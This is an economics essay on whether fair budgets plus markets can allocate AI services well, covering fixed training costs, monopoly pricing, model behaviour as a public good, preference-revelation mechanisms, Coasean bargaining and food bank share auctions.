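In *Redistribution through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) study how a government should design a market when it cares about inequality but cannot see who is poor. They point out that the second welfare theorem fails in this setting because people have private information and may refuse to take part. In the published version (2021), they explain that the best policy depends on where the inequality lies. If sellers are much poorer than buyers, or the reverse, the government should tax trades and pay the proceeds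 to the poorer side. If the inequality is among the buyers, it may do better to hold the price down and ration the good. This second case is closer to AI service, where Victor and Marta are both buyers.

Akbarpour and colleagues extend the analysis to goods of different quality that a public body gives out or sells. The body sees some facts about people, such as their income bracket, and learns their willingness to pay from their choices. It uses both to estimate their welfare weights.

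If one person would pay $500,000 for a house and another only $50,000, the lower bidder is probably poorer, so willingness to pay is some evidence of who needs money more. If one person would pay $10 for a cinema ticket and another $1, they probably just differ in how much they want to see the film. Akbarpour and colleagues conclude that market prices are best in many cases, perhaps most, even for a government that cares a great deal about inequality. Rationing is worthwhile only when low willingness to pay is a strong sign of disadvantage.

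A simple case shows how strong. Let people's willingness to pay, r, range evenly from 0 to 1, let welfare weights average 1, and suppose that everyone gets an equal share of the money raised. The formula of Akbarpour and colleagues then gives the social value of providing the good to someone who would pay r as:

(2r − 1) + the total weight of everyone who would pay more than r

The bracketed part is the effect on revenue. The rest appears because better terms for one person also have to benefit everyone who would pay more. As r rises, the revenue part grows at a rate of 2, while the total weight shrinks at a rate equal to the average weight of people at r. Higher bidders should therefore get the good unless the average weight exceeds 2 at some level of willingness to pay.

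If people who bid very little for AI have an average weight of 1.5, the public body should sell all of it at the market price. If their average weight is 3, it should set some aside. Marta's own weight may be far higher than that, but some of the people who bid as little as she does are rich and have no use for AI.

Akbarpour and colleagues find a further reason to depart from market prices when the body can see that a group is poor but cannot pay the group cash. It may be best to offer a basic version of the good free, provided everyone in the group wants it, and better versions at a reduced price. But if the body can pay cash to that group alone, it should never give the good free to all of them. This last result helps defenders of the policy reply, but not where the cash is missing.

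The case for market prices is stronger when the customers are companies. Akbarpour and colleagues expect the revenue from such sales to be worth more than a discount for the buyers. Hammond (2000) discusses a related result from 1971 in *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem*. Under that result, a government without lump-sum transfers should still keep production efficient if it can tax each good separately and prevent changes in profits from upsetting people's incomes. If a bakery pays more for computing than a law firm does, moving some computing from the law firm to the bakery could increase total output. The government should let both pay the same price, and tax or subsidise the final goods people buy.

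For individual customers, the answer probably depends on the service. A $2 AI picture is like the cinema ticket, and its price is a reasonable guide to who wants it. A night's work by the best model, at a price only people like Victor can afford, is more like the house. A public computing centre could sell most of the model's hours at $150 each and offer the rest at $5 by lottery, with a one in five chance of winning. Victor values an hour at $400, so he would buy one for a sure gain of $250 rather than enter a lottery worth $79 to him. Marta would enter the lottery, but she would still have a four in five chance of going to her hearing without help.

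## Do fixed costs and a few large sellers undo the reply?

Each hour of AI that Hanna and Luis bought cost the company $10 to supply, however many hours it sold. Real AI companies also have to spend a lot to train the model first, but each further question then costs them very little to answer. Fixed costs like these violate the theorem's convexity condition for production. The theorem also requires that no seller can influence prices, but only a few companies sell the most capable models.

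Fixing budgets first and leaving the rest to the market can sometimes still work when one of the theorem's conditions fails. Suppose the company adds a $5 markup to the price of every hour. Hanna and Luis both stop buying while another hour is still worth more to them than it costs to provide, whichever of them is richer. A regulator can remove the markup and leave the legislature to set budgets, because neither decision depends on the other.

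Large fixed costs can make the market's efficiency depend on how money is distributed, which is a more serious problem for the plan. A government then cannot choose budgets on grounds of fairness alone, because some budgets lead to waste that marginal-cost pricing will not remove.

### Paying for a model once

Suppose training a model costs $1,000 and serving each user costs $2. If 100 people subscribe, the company breaks even at $12 each. But 40 of them value the service at only $5, so they leave. The remaining 60, who value it at $30, must then cover the whole $1,000, which raises the break-even price to about $18.67. The 40 go without something that is worth $5 to them and would cost $2 to supply. That wastes $3 per person, or $120 in total, even though the company makes no profit.

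There is also no competitive equilibrium. If the company took the price as given, it would want to sell without limit at any price above $2, and at $2 or less it would never train the model. Heal (1998), in *The Economics of Increasing Returns*, describes this as a general problem when average cost keeps falling as output grows. He thinks Adam Smith was wrong to credit markets with both the gains from large-scale production and the efficiency of the invisible hand, because the two are incompatible in the standard theory of competition. But he is also puzzled that competition seems to work well in practice, and suspects that economists have missed something.

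Fairer budgets can reduce the waste. Suppose the 40 bid only $5 because they are poor, and that with equal budgets all 100 people would pay $20, the average of the earlier bids. The price returns to $12 and everyone subscribes, so nothing is wasted.

Equal budgets can also mean that nobody trains the model. Suppose 20 rich people would pay up to $55 each and the other 80 would pay nothing. Charging the 20 $52 each would cover the cost of training the model and supplying it to them. If equal budgets spread the same $1,100 evenly, each of the 100 would pay up to $11, which is below the break-even price of $12. Leaving the model untrained is then efficient, because training it and supplying it to everyone would cost $1,200, but it would be worth only $1,100 to them.

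The size of the problem depends on what share of the cost is fixed. Training accounts for $10 of the $12 here. If the service were an agent that worked all night and cost $50 per user to run, the break-even price would be $60, and far fewer people would leave because of the fixed cost.

### Hotelling's remedy

The American economist Harold Hotelling thought the public should pay such fixed costs. His 1938 paper, *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (reprinted 1990), revived an argument by the French engineer Jules Dupuit that welfare is greatest when everything sells at marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Hotelling therefore objected to the toll bridges that had recently reappeared around New York. In *The Relation of Prices to Marginal Costs in an Optimum System* (reprinted 1990), he proposed cutting railway and electricity rates drastically and replacing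 the lost revenue largely with taxes on incomes, inheritances and the site value of land.

For the AI model, this means a price of $2. All 100 people subscribe and the $120 of waste disappears, but the government has to raise $1,000. A tax on the site value of land would do little harm, like other taxes on pure rent. But an income tax that wastes more than 12 cents per dollar raised would waste more than the $120 saved.

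Somebody also has to pay the tax. If all 100 users pay $10 each, the 40 each gain $3 from the cheap service but lose $10 in tax. A tax of $2 on each of them and about $15.33 on each of the other 60 would leave everyone better off than under the $18.67 price. But the tax office would have to know who values the service at $5 and who values it at $30.

Low prices also make it hard to tell whether the model was worth training. At $2, the company takes in $200 whether its users value the service at $3 or $300. Somebody has to estimate the model's value before spending the $1,000, and people who want it have a reason to exaggerate if others will pay.

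### When every equilibrium is wasteful

In a marginal-cost equilibrium, people buy what they like best within their budgets, companies charge marginal cost, owners or taxpayers cover any losses, and supply equals demand. Roger Guesnerie showed in the 1970s that such an equilibrium may be inefficient. Until then, economists had been fairly confident for decades that it would be efficient.

In 1979, Donald Brown and Geoffrey Heal gave a simple geometric example in which efficiency depends on how resources are distributed. As Heal later described it, the economy's total resources are fixed. For some divisions of them among people, every marginal-cost equilibrium is inefficient. For other divisions, some equilibria are efficient and some are not. Heal concluded that the traditional separation of equity from efficiency depends on assuming convexity.

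A numerical example shows how this can happen. Ann has $100 and Ben has $50. Training a model costs $40, and using it afterwards costs nothing. With the model, Ann is as well off as she would be without it on 25 per cent more money, and Ben is as well off as he would be on twice as much. Ben owns the AI company, so if it trains the model and charges the marginal cost of zero, he bears the $40 loss. There are two equilibria to consider:

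- **The company does not train the model.** Ann would pay up to $20 for it and Ben up to $25. Together that is more than the $40 cost, so both would gain if the company trained the model and Ann paid $18 and Ben $22.
- **The company trains the model and Ben pays for it.** Ann has the model and $100, and Ben has the model and $10. Ann would give up the model for $25 and Ben would give it up for $10. Without the model there would be $40 more to share, so both could be better off.

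Each outcome is wasteful compared with some version of the other. Ben would gladly pay half the cost of the model, but paying all of it leaves him with so little money that doubling its value does him little good.

If the $150 is divided equally and Ben still bears the loss, Ann has $75 and Ben has $35 after training. They would want $53.75 in total to give up the model, which is more than the $40 saved, so training is efficient. If Ben starts with only $30, not training is efficient, because they would pay at most $39 in total for the model. But if Ben starts with between about $33 and $57, neither equilibrium is efficient. A government that chose a division in that range because it seemed fair could not rely on marginal-cost prices to make the outcome efficient.

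The problem is smaller for some kinds of fair budget. In *The Optimality of Regulated Pricing*, Brown and Heal (1984) prove that at least one marginal-cost equilibrium is efficient if two conditions hold. First, a household that owns 1% of one resource must own 1% of every other resource and of the company, and likewise for any other percentage. Second, a household whose budget doubles must buy twice as much of everything if prices stay the same. Equal ownership of everything meets the first condition, which helps defenders of equal budgets. The second is harder to believe, since people who become twice as rich may well spend more than twice as much on AI.

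Sharing the loss differently would also help Ann and Ben. If Ann keeps her $100 and Ben his $50, but she pays two-thirds of the $40 loss, training becomes efficient. They would then want $55 to give up the model. A plan for fair budgets therefore has to settle who pays for unprofitable models as well as who gets the money. Even then, the outcome without a model is a wasteful equilibrium, so the economy could get stuck there.

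Chichilnisky and Heal (1991) show in *Robustly Efficient Equilibria in Non-Convex Economies* that an efficient marginal-cost equilibrium exists for every technology and every pattern of ownership only if total demand does not depend on who owns what. This is a demanding condition, and Ann and Ben's original tastes do not meet it, because demand for AI rose when Ben had more of the money.

Chichilnisky and Heal also prove, for a broad class of economies with increasing returns, that arbitrarily small changes in tastes, ownership or technology can leave an economy with no efficient equilibrium. But this result concerns perfect efficiency, which governments never achieve, and the loss from a small change may be small. The wide range of bad divisions in Ann and Ben's example seems more worrying.

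### Deciding which models to train

Fixed costs weaken the second welfare theorem less than they weaken the plan based on it. Brown and Heal prove that, in their two-household economy, suitable lump-sum transfers can still make any efficient allocation a marginal-cost equilibrium, provided both households consume some of every good. For Ann and Ben, one such transfer is a payment of $18 from Ann towards the model.

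*The Second Welfare Theorem in Nonconvex Economies Revisited* (Cornet, February 2026) extends the theorem to a wider range of economies, using a general form of the marginal-cost rule. It also allows technologies with "inward kinks", which earlier work ruled out. Such a kink can occur at the level of output where training a new model becomes cheaper than getting more work out of an old one.

These results support the conditional reply more than the policy reply. They concern companies that price at marginal cost, even at a loss, and a government that knows the right transfers. A company that wants a profit would not charge $2 for the service in the earlier example unless somebody else paid for training.

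One option is to treat the decision to train a model as a public one. Hammond and Villar (1997), in *Efficiency with Non-Convexities*, argue that a large set-up cost is nearly always a matter for public policy, even when a private company pays it, because the project changes prices for many other people. In their model, once the set-up decisions are fixed, the rest of the economy meets the usual convexity conditions and can be left to ordinary markets.

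Hammond and Villar offer two ways of judging the set-up decisions. Under the first, a decision stands unless everyone, taking into account the effect on prices, would approve some alternative and the taxes to fund it. Under the second, each person faces their own charge for each possible decision, and the charges lead everyone to prefer the same one. For example, if Ann's charge for the model is $18 and Ben's is $22, both want it trained. Hammond and Villar prove counterparts of both welfare theorems for these arrangements.

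Setting personal charges, however, requires knowing what the model is worth to each person, and Ann has a reason to say that it is worth only $5 to her. A public body might do better to estimate the model's value from surveys or trials and accept some mistakes. Spending could still determine who uses the model, but the market alone would no longer determine whether it is trained.

### A few large sellers

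Fixed costs also limit the number of sellers, because each has to train its own model. If two companies shared the 100 users equally, each would need $22 per user to break even instead of $12. Heal quotes John Stuart Mill making the same point in 1848 about London's gas and water companies. Mill also doubted that a few companies would keep prices low: "When competitors are so few, they always end by agreeing not to compete."

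Few companies are near the front in AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 topped Artificial Analysis's benchmark index with a score of 58. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and another Anthropic model sharing the lead at 53 earlier that month. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported Xiaomi's claim of 46.3 for a model that anyone can download. Any company with enough chips can sell the use of such a model, which should hold down prices for the work it does well. Market power is therefore likely to be greatest for tasks that only the leading models can do.

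Suppose one company is the only seller to the 100 users and charges the most profitable price. If 60 of them value the service at $30 and 40 value it at $5, the company charges $30, the 40 don't buy, and it makes $680 after paying for training. If equal budgets lead everyone to value the service at $20, it charges $20, serves all 100 and makes $800.

Redistribution has ended the waste in this case, but the company's owners receive all the gains from the service. The 40 now pay $20 for something worth $20 to them, so they are no better off than if they had spent the money elsewhere. If all 100 people owned equal shares in the company, each would get $8 back. A regulator can deal with excessive prices separately from budgets, but profits are part of somebody's budget, so a plan for fair budgets has to cover them.

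Price tiers make it harder to infer anything from what people pay. Suppose the company adds a basic plan for $5, with a limit on messages that the 40 poorer users rarely reach. Both plans cost $2 per user to serve. If the 60 richer users would value the basic plan at $10, the company would have to cut its full price from $30 to $25 to stop them switching. It would lose $300 from the price cut and make only $120 in profit from the 40 new subscribers. So it tightens the limit until the basic plan is worth only $6 to the richer users, and charges them $29 for the full one. Its profit is then $60 higher than without the basic plan.

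The $24 gap between the two prices has nothing to do with cost, and the company tightened the limit only to keep richer users from switching. Even so, the 40 now have some service, and they had none under the single price of $30. Heal discusses an extreme version of this, in which a company charges each customer exactly what the service is worth to them. In principle, this could pay for efficient production without a subsidy, but the company would need to know a great deal about its customers and would keep all the gains.

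A high price can reflect scarcity rather than market power. When chips are scarce, giving Marta an hour of chip time means Victor cannot have it, so the real cost of that hour includes what he would have paid. Outsiders who see only the price of a tier cannot easily tell how much of it reflects scarcity, how much pays for training and how much is profit.

Governments could instead auction the right to serve a market to the company that offers to charge users the least. The American economist Harold Demsetz proposed this in 1968, and Brown and Heal build on his idea. With the original 100 users, bidding would lower the price to $18.67, which would remove the monopoly profit but still exclude the 40. Brown and Heal would therefore let the government tax some services and subsidise others. They were thinking of telephones, where a tax on long-distance calls would pay for cheaper local ones.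 A tax on business use of AI could similarly pay for cheaper household plans, but the government would need to know how much each group's use changes with price.

### Capabilities that money does not buy

Some AI capabilities are not on general sale at any price. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

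Redistributing money does not remove such limits. Suppose a bank and a small clinic each have $100,000 to spend on finding weaknesses in their computer systems, and OpenAI approves only the bank. The clinic may envy the bank despite having the same budget, because it cannot buy what the bank can.

The limit may still be right. A criminal who paid the full price for an hour of the model would not be paying for the damage to the companies he attacked, and sellers could not easily work out what to charge him for that damage. Vetting customers is crude, but probably better than selling to anyone who can afford the model.

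But the selection can itself favour the rich. A bank with a security department and lawyers will find it easier to show that it can be trusted than a clinic whose receptionist looks after the computers. If OpenAI approves organisations on that basis, large ones will keep their advantage even after budgets become fair. The clinic may still benefit if an approved tester finds a flaw in software that many clinics use and the maker fixes it. But the clinic cannot bid for that work, so it depends on OpenAI to choose testers who will look at clinics' software as well as banks'.

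## Can spending decide how a model that everyone shares behaves?

The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. This is part of the model's shared behaviour, so it applies to both the bank and the clinic. It also affects people who have never used the model, because it may protect them from an attack.

A public good is something that everyone gets in the same amount and that one person can use without leaving less for others. The behaviour of a shared model fits this definition, although some people may dislike it.

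### One default for ten people

Suppose companies use a model to write to their customers, and its developer must choose a default that users cannot change. The model either sends one message and waits, or writes every day until it gets an answer. Claire sells insurance and earns $900 a month. She would pay 10 per cent of her income for daily messages, because more people would reply. The nine people who would receive the messages earn $100 a month each, and each would pay 5 per cent of their income to prevent daily messages.

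If money decides, the daily messages win by $90 to $45. If everyone instead had the average income of $180 and still offered the same share of it, Claire would offer $18 and the other nine $9 each, so the messages would lose by $18 to $81. At those shares, the messages win only if Claire earns more than $600 of the ten people's combined $1,800.

A developer that tries to please its best customers may choose much the same defaults as an auction would produce, even though developers do not auction their defaults. People who only receive the messages have even less influence, since they have no subscription to cancel.

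So far the example supports the conditional reply, because equal budgets reversed a bad result. The problem is collecting the money. Suppose the developer will choose whichever default attracts more money, and Claire pays $18. Three of the nine could outbid her by paying $6.01 each. Those three would each gain $2.99 after paying, while the other six would each gain $9 without paying. Everybody would rather be one of the six, but if seven people wait for the others to pay, the remaining two would have to pay more than the $18 they would gain between them to outbid Claire.

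Marta had no such temptation when she bid for an hour of AI, because she would not get the hour unless she paid. The temptation is stronger with nine million people than with nine, since one person's $9 will almost never change the result. A single large company on Claire's side would not face this problem.

### A different price for each person

Much shared behaviour comes in degrees. For example, a developer can spend more time testing a model's refusals, so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition for an efficient amount of a public good. The amounts that each person would pay for one more unit must add up to the cost of that unit. If ten people would each pay $20 for another hour of testing that costs $150, the developer should do it, even though none of them would buy it alone.

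The sum can depend on who has the money. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, gives an example that works for Ann and Ben. They have $100 to divide between Ann's spending, Ben's spending and hours of testing, which cost $1 each. Ann's utility is her spending × testing, and Ben's is his spending × testing², so he cares more about testing. For one more hour, Ann would pay her spending divided by the hours of testing, and Ben would pay twice his. Samuelson's condition then becomes:

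hours of testing = Ann's spending + 2 × Ben's spending

If Ann and Ben each have $20 to spend, the efficient amount of testing is 60 hours. It rises to 65 hours if Ben has $30 and Ann has $5, and falls to 52.5 hours if Ben has $5 and Ann has $42.50. The developer cannot work out the right amount of testing until somebody has settled the distribution of money.

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person a different price, chosen so that everybody wants the same amount, whereas in an ordinary market people pay the same price and choose different amounts. Suppose Ben has a budget of $60 and pays 67 cents an hour, while Ann has $40 and pays 33 cents. Both then want 60 hours, which cost Ben $40 and Ann $20.

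The second welfare theorem needs prices like these once the economy includes public goods. Duncan Foley proved a version of it in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* (1970). *An Extension of the Second Welfare Theorem to Economies with Nonconvexities* (Khan and Vohra, 1986) extended his result to producers with increasing returns, which would include AI companies. In the extended theorem, the personal prices for a public good add up to the price its producer faces, as 67 cents and 33 cents add up to $1.

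But these prices, like the personal charges for training a model, give people a reason to understate what they want. Suppose Ben pretends to have Ann's tastes. His price falls to 60 cents, hers rises to 40, and they get 50 hours of testing. Ben now pays $30 instead of $40, and by his true tastes he is better off (30 × 50² is 75,000, while 20 × 60² is 72,000). Ann still has $20 left but gets ten fewer hours of testing. In a country of millions, Ben could claim not to care about testing at all, pay nothing, and hardly notice the difference in the model.

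### Getting honest answers

Economists have designed taxes that deal with this problem. In *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, Ledyard and Groves (1977) describe a scheme that lets people understate their wishes, and in which both the supply of public goods and each person's tax depend on what people report. The outcome is efficient if people take the prices of private goods as given and each person reports whatever suits them best, given the others' reports. Ledyard and Groves (1980) proved that such an outcome exists in a wide range of economies.

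A simpler rule, named after Theodore Groves and Edward Clarke, shows how a tax can reward honesty:

1. Each person states what their preferred default is worth to them, and the side with the larger total wins.
2. Anyone whose statement changed the result pays what the change cost everybody else.

Under the original incomes, Claire states $90 for the messages and the nine state $5 each against them. The messages would have lost without her, so she pays $45, the total the nine stated. She would have paid the same if she had stated $1,000, but if she had stated $40 she would have lost something worth $90 to her. Under equal incomes, the nine win by such a wide margin that no one person's statement changes the result, so nobody pays.

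The rule gets honest answers even when budgets are unequal, but Claire still wins. The nine also receive no compensation, because paying them her $45 would give them a reason to exaggerate their losses. A developer who wanted spending to decide would therefore need both fair budgets and a rule of this kind.

Collusion can defeat the rule. Suppose two of the nine each claim that the messages would cost them $1,000. The messages lose, and neither person pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough to block them. One person with two accounts could do the same. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to make many theoretical market designs practical, because agents can report preferences and verify identities cheaply. Reliable identity checks would stop the person with two accounts, but not two people who coordinate their claims.

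### When the distribution of money does not matter

A developer would have an easier job if the right amount of testing were the same whoever had the money. Cornes and Bergstrom (1983), in *Independence of Allocative Efficiency from Distribution in the Theory of Public Goods*, worked out when this is so. Leaving aside some technical conditions, each person's utility must have the form:

A(Y) × spending + B(Y)

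Here Y is the amount of the public good. A must be the same for everyone, but B can differ between people. An extra dollar then changes everyone's willingness to pay for more of the public good by the same amount. If a dollar moves from Ann to Ben, his willingness to pay rises by as much as hers falls, so the total doesn't change. For example, if Ben had Ann's tastes, 50 hours of testing would be efficient however they divided the other $50.

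Claire and the nine do not meet the condition. With an extra dollar, Claire would pay 10 cents more to have the messages, and one of the nine would pay 5 cents more not to have them. Many disputes about defaults are probably similar, with people on both sides willing to pay more as they get richer.

Quasi-linear utility is the special case where A is constant, so wealth has no effect on what people would pay. Bergstrom thinks this assumption is unrealistic for public goods. If it were true, rich communities would choose the same public goods as poor ones, and the evidence strongly contradicts this.

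Even where the condition holds, extreme inequality can change which amounts of the public good are efficient. In another of Bergstrom's examples, two people share 3 units of wealth, and each person's utility is their own spending plus √Y, where Y is the amount of the public good. As long as both have something to spend, the efficient amount is 1 unit. But if one person owns everything and considers only his own utility, he provides a quarter of a unit. This is also efficient, because providing more would make him worse off and the other person has nothing to pay him with. *On strong independence of allocative efficiency from distribution* (Kleinberg, Ma and Weiss, 2012) shows that when people have different tastes, not every redistribution of private goods is guaranteed to be efficient.

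Bergstrom argues that Musgrave's branches can remain separate, because the allocation branch can still find the right amount of a public good if it knows what rule the distribution branch will follow. A developer could try something similar by counting the share of income each person would give instead of the dollars. Claire would give 10 per cent and the nine would give 45 per cent between them, so the messages lose, as they did under equal incomes. The developer could do this before any money changes hands, but would have to know people's incomes and assume that they would give the same shares after redistribution.

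### Emission permits

A debate about carbon dioxide shows how much distribution can matter when people share a public good. Governments can set the world's total emissions, give each country some permits, and let countries trade them. Economists had generally assumed that the initial shares affect who gets richer, but not whether the outcome is efficient.

Chichilnisky and Heal (1994), in *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions?*, questioned the usual argument for trading emission permits, that it makes the last ton cut cost the same everywhere. They argued that equal costs are efficient only if, in effect, we ignore distribution between countries or can make lump-sum transfers between them. Chichilnisky, Heal and Starrett (1993), in *International Emission Permits*, had proved that, of the infinitely many ways to divide a given total of permits, in general only a finite number lead to an efficient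 outcome.

Ann and Ben's testing helps to explain this. Sixty hours is efficient if each of them has $20 to spend. If Ben has $30 and Ann $10 instead, together they would pay about $1.17 for another hour that costs $1, so 60 hours is too few. Each total number of hours is right for only one division of the money. The division of permits affects each country's wealth, so a total that is right for one division will usually be wrong for another.

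This result assumes that governments have no other way to redistribute between countries, and Chichilnisky and colleagues note that infinitely many divisions may be efficient if tastes are quasi-linear. Chichilnisky and Hammond (2016) point out in *The Kyoto Protocol and Beyond* that the 1994 result does not allow for countries exchanging goods for permits. If total world emissions stay fixed and each country gets enough permits to afford what it would have had without trade, a competitive permit market leaves every country at least as well off. All of them can gain unless the emissions were already going where they produced most.

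*Problems of Equity and Efficiency* raises a more practical objection. Wider permit trading could bring more money to poor countries, but officials cannot fully verify the emission cuts claimed for projects there. A scheme that redistributes more is therefore less likely to reduce emissions efficiently.

The theoretical objections limit the result but don't overturn it. For example, a regulator could cap the number of automated sales messages and let companies trade permits to send them. Trading could then allocate the permits fairly well, but it would not reveal the right cap. That would depend on how much people would pay to receive fewer messages, and therefore on their budgets.

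### Whose goals does the model serve?

Claire's messages bother people even though the model does exactly what she wants. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues the goals of whoever operates it, and socially aligned if it also takes account of its effects on everybody else. Claire's model may be well aligned with her but badly aligned with society, because it writes to nine annoyed people every day.

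The market rewards direct alignment more reliably than social alignment, because the operator is the one who pays. Claire will cancel her subscription if her model ignores her instructions, but the nine have no subscription to cancel if it annoys them. Equal budgets would let each of them buy a model that follows their own instructions, but they might then use it to annoy somebody else. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment depends on governance. They want governments to enforce existing norms on developers and operators, and they think AI systems will need new norms of their own.

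### Bargaining with money and with votes

Others hope that the people affected can settle such conflicts themselves. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). The British economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal without a regulator if bargaining took little time and money. Krier expects AI agents to meet that condition. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent could charge diesel trucks to use it, and a truck's agent could pay or choose another route.

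Krier proposes two ways of bargaining. On commercial matters, such as delivery routes, willingness to pay decides. On community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, everybody gets an equal vote whatever their wealth. (He would also subsidise agents for poor people.)

In a vote, the daily messages would lose nine to one, whatever anyone earned. Voting is also free, so nobody is tempted to let others pay. But a vote doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose everyone has the same income, and Claire would pay $18 for some other default that the other nine would each pay $1 to avoid. She would still lose nine to one, even though the default matters twice as much to her as to all of them together.

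A lot therefore depends on which matters count as commercial, and Krier's example leaves this unclear. He first says that equal votes should decide neighbourhood character, but then describes a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood and has to find the price at which every homeowner would agree. Rich people would have a reason to call a dispute commercial, while the majority would have a reason to call it a community matter and settle it by vote.

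Bargaining with money must also start with either Claire having a right to send messages or the nine having a right to quiet. Krier concedes that this choice can change the outcome as well as who ends up richer. A poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs cash, and people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Under the original incomes, say each of the nine would pay $5 to stop the messages but want $12 to put up with them.

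- If Claire has the right to send messages, the nine can offer her $45 to stop. She wants at least $90, so the messages continue.
- If the nine have the right to quiet, Claire has to pay them $108. She will pay at most $90, so the messages never start.

A plan for fair budgets would therefore have to allocate these rights as well as money. Krier would start from the rights in existing law and let democratic politics change them. The law now lets developers choose many model defaults, so they would start with that choice.

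Who starts with the right also affects how bargaining fails. When Claire has it, the nine have to raise money, and each can wait for the others to pay. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond to name their price for a factory's pollution. Fast agents would make it easier to find the other residents. But if the residents had to pay the factory to stop, an agent that served its user well might advise her to stay out of the coalition and enjoy the clean air anyway. Each agent could promise to pay only if enough others did, which would make joining safer, but staying out would still be cheaper.

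When the nine have the right, any of them can hold out for more. Krier suggests that people in this position form a club. Each member privately enters the lowest amount they would accept, and all receive the same price. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating. This is doubtful if everyone has to agree, because the highest entry then sets the price. If eight people would accept $5 and the ninth wants $8, Claire pays each of them $8. If the ninth enters $9.90 instead, Claire still accepts, because her total of $89.10 is under $90, and the ninth gets $1.90 more.

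Krier would discourage habitual exaggeration with a fee that rises with the price a person claims. The fee could stop some exaggeration, but a poor person who really did need a high price would also have to pay it.

### Would more models solve the problem?

Krier expects competition to help, because users who dislike one provider's policies can move to another. Many companies can also adapt existing models for different customers. If everybody could choose their own model, a model's behaviour might no longer be a public good.

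Some kinds of behaviour can be set separately for each user. Suppose that, with equal incomes, Claire would pay $18 for a model that answers formally, and the other nine users would pay $9 each for one that chats. If they all have to share one version, the nine get the chatty model and Claire goes without. A setting for tone gives everyone what they want without affecting anyone else. Tone is then a private good, and a price can cover any extra cost of supplying it.

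The daily messages are a harder problem, because they continue even when all ten people have their favourite model. If Claire chooses a model that writes every day and the other nine choose models that never do, the nine still get her messages. The messages remain worth $18 to her and cost the others $81.

The nine might buy filters. At $3 each, the filters would cut their total loss from $81 to $27, which is still more than Claire gains. At $1 each, the filters would cost $9, so letting Claire send the messages and filtering them out would be better overall than a ban. The nine would still be paying for a problem Claire created, unless she had to buy the filters.

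Custom models may also differ less than they seem to. Shahidi and colleagues note that some agent providers train their own foundation models, the large models on which other products run, while others adapt another company's model. Those that adapt a model depend on that company's terms. If providers need their own foundation models to succeed, the market for agents may become as concentrated as the market for foundation models.

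Some refusals protect people only if every capable model has them. If ten models refuse to help design a dangerous virus and an eleventh does help, an attacker will use the eleventh, so the other ten companies' customers are no safer than anyone else. More competition increases the danger because each new model gives the attacker another chance. Krier accepts that bargaining cannot deal with such risks and wants the state to set limits that no provider or user can bargain away. Governments will have difficulty enforcing these limits on models that people can download and alter.

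## Where have fair budgets followed by a market been tried?

No country has made everybody's budget fair and then left the rest to prices. Some organisations have done something similar for a single kind of good, by inventing a currency, sharing it out according to a rule and letting people spend it. American food banks use such a currency to get donated food, business students to get places on courses, and researchers to get time on supercomputers.

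### Donated food

Feeding America, a non-profit, distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the queue it used until 2005. Staff offered each truckload to the food bank that had received least relative to its need, which had four to six hours to accept. Every area got about the same weight of food per client. But food banks got three-quarters of their food from other donors, and Feeding America didn't know what was already in their warehouses, so it kept offering potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which had a warehouse full of them.

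Charging money would have shown which food banks wanted the potatoes, but food banks in rich areas can raise more money and might have bought all the best loads. Prendergast (2016), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, points out that an invented currency can in theory let prices guide what each food bank chooses while Feeding America sets the budgets according to need. The conditional reply makes the same argument about AI.

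Prendergast and the rest of a committee, mostly food bank directors, designed a system that works like this:

1. Feeding America gives each food bank a budget of "shares" in proportion to its need, which depends on how many people in its area are poor and how poor they are.
2. Twice each weekday, food banks send in sealed bids for truckloads. The highest bidder gets the load and pays what it bid. If nobody wants a load, a food bank can bid as low as −2,000 shares, which means that it receives shares for taking the food away.
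3. At midnight, Feeding America hands out all the shares that food banks spent that day, again according to need. If they spent 10,000, a food bank with 1 per cent of the total need gets 100.

Food banks can save shares but cannot exchange them for money. Feeding America stops giving shares to any food bank that has saved 200,000, because it assumes that food bank doesn't need more.

Even when budgets are proportional to need, small food banks are at a disadvantage because food is sold by the truckload. Suppose a load of cereal costs 4,000 shares. A large food bank that receives 500 shares a night can save enough in eight days, while a small one that receives 50 needs eighty days. Food banks with below-median need can therefore borrow shares without interest and repay them with at least half of what they receive each night. Between 2008 and 2011, about 11 per cent of winning bids used credit,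 mostly for expensive food. Small food banks can also bid together and split a load.

Feeding America offered to have an employee bid on behalf of any food bank that found the auctions intimidating. Food banks have used this service only when their directors were on holiday. A committee could give extra shares to food banks in unusual difficulty, but it had never met by the time Prendergast wrote, because nobody had appealed to it.

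### What the food market achieved

The auctions showed how much the food banks' wants differed. From 2005 to 2011, a pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, largely because food banks already got a lot of produce from other donors. Food banks that had plenty of food bought small amounts of the expensive foods and did not spend all their shares, which lowered prices for the other food banks.

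Food banks that mainly bought cheap food got 66 per cent more of it than under the queue, and 10 per cent more of the expensive food. Prendergast calls them "food poor", meaning they have few other donors. But he identified them by what they bought, so these figures do not measure how the poorest areas fared. The published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) reports that small food banks acquired 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition.

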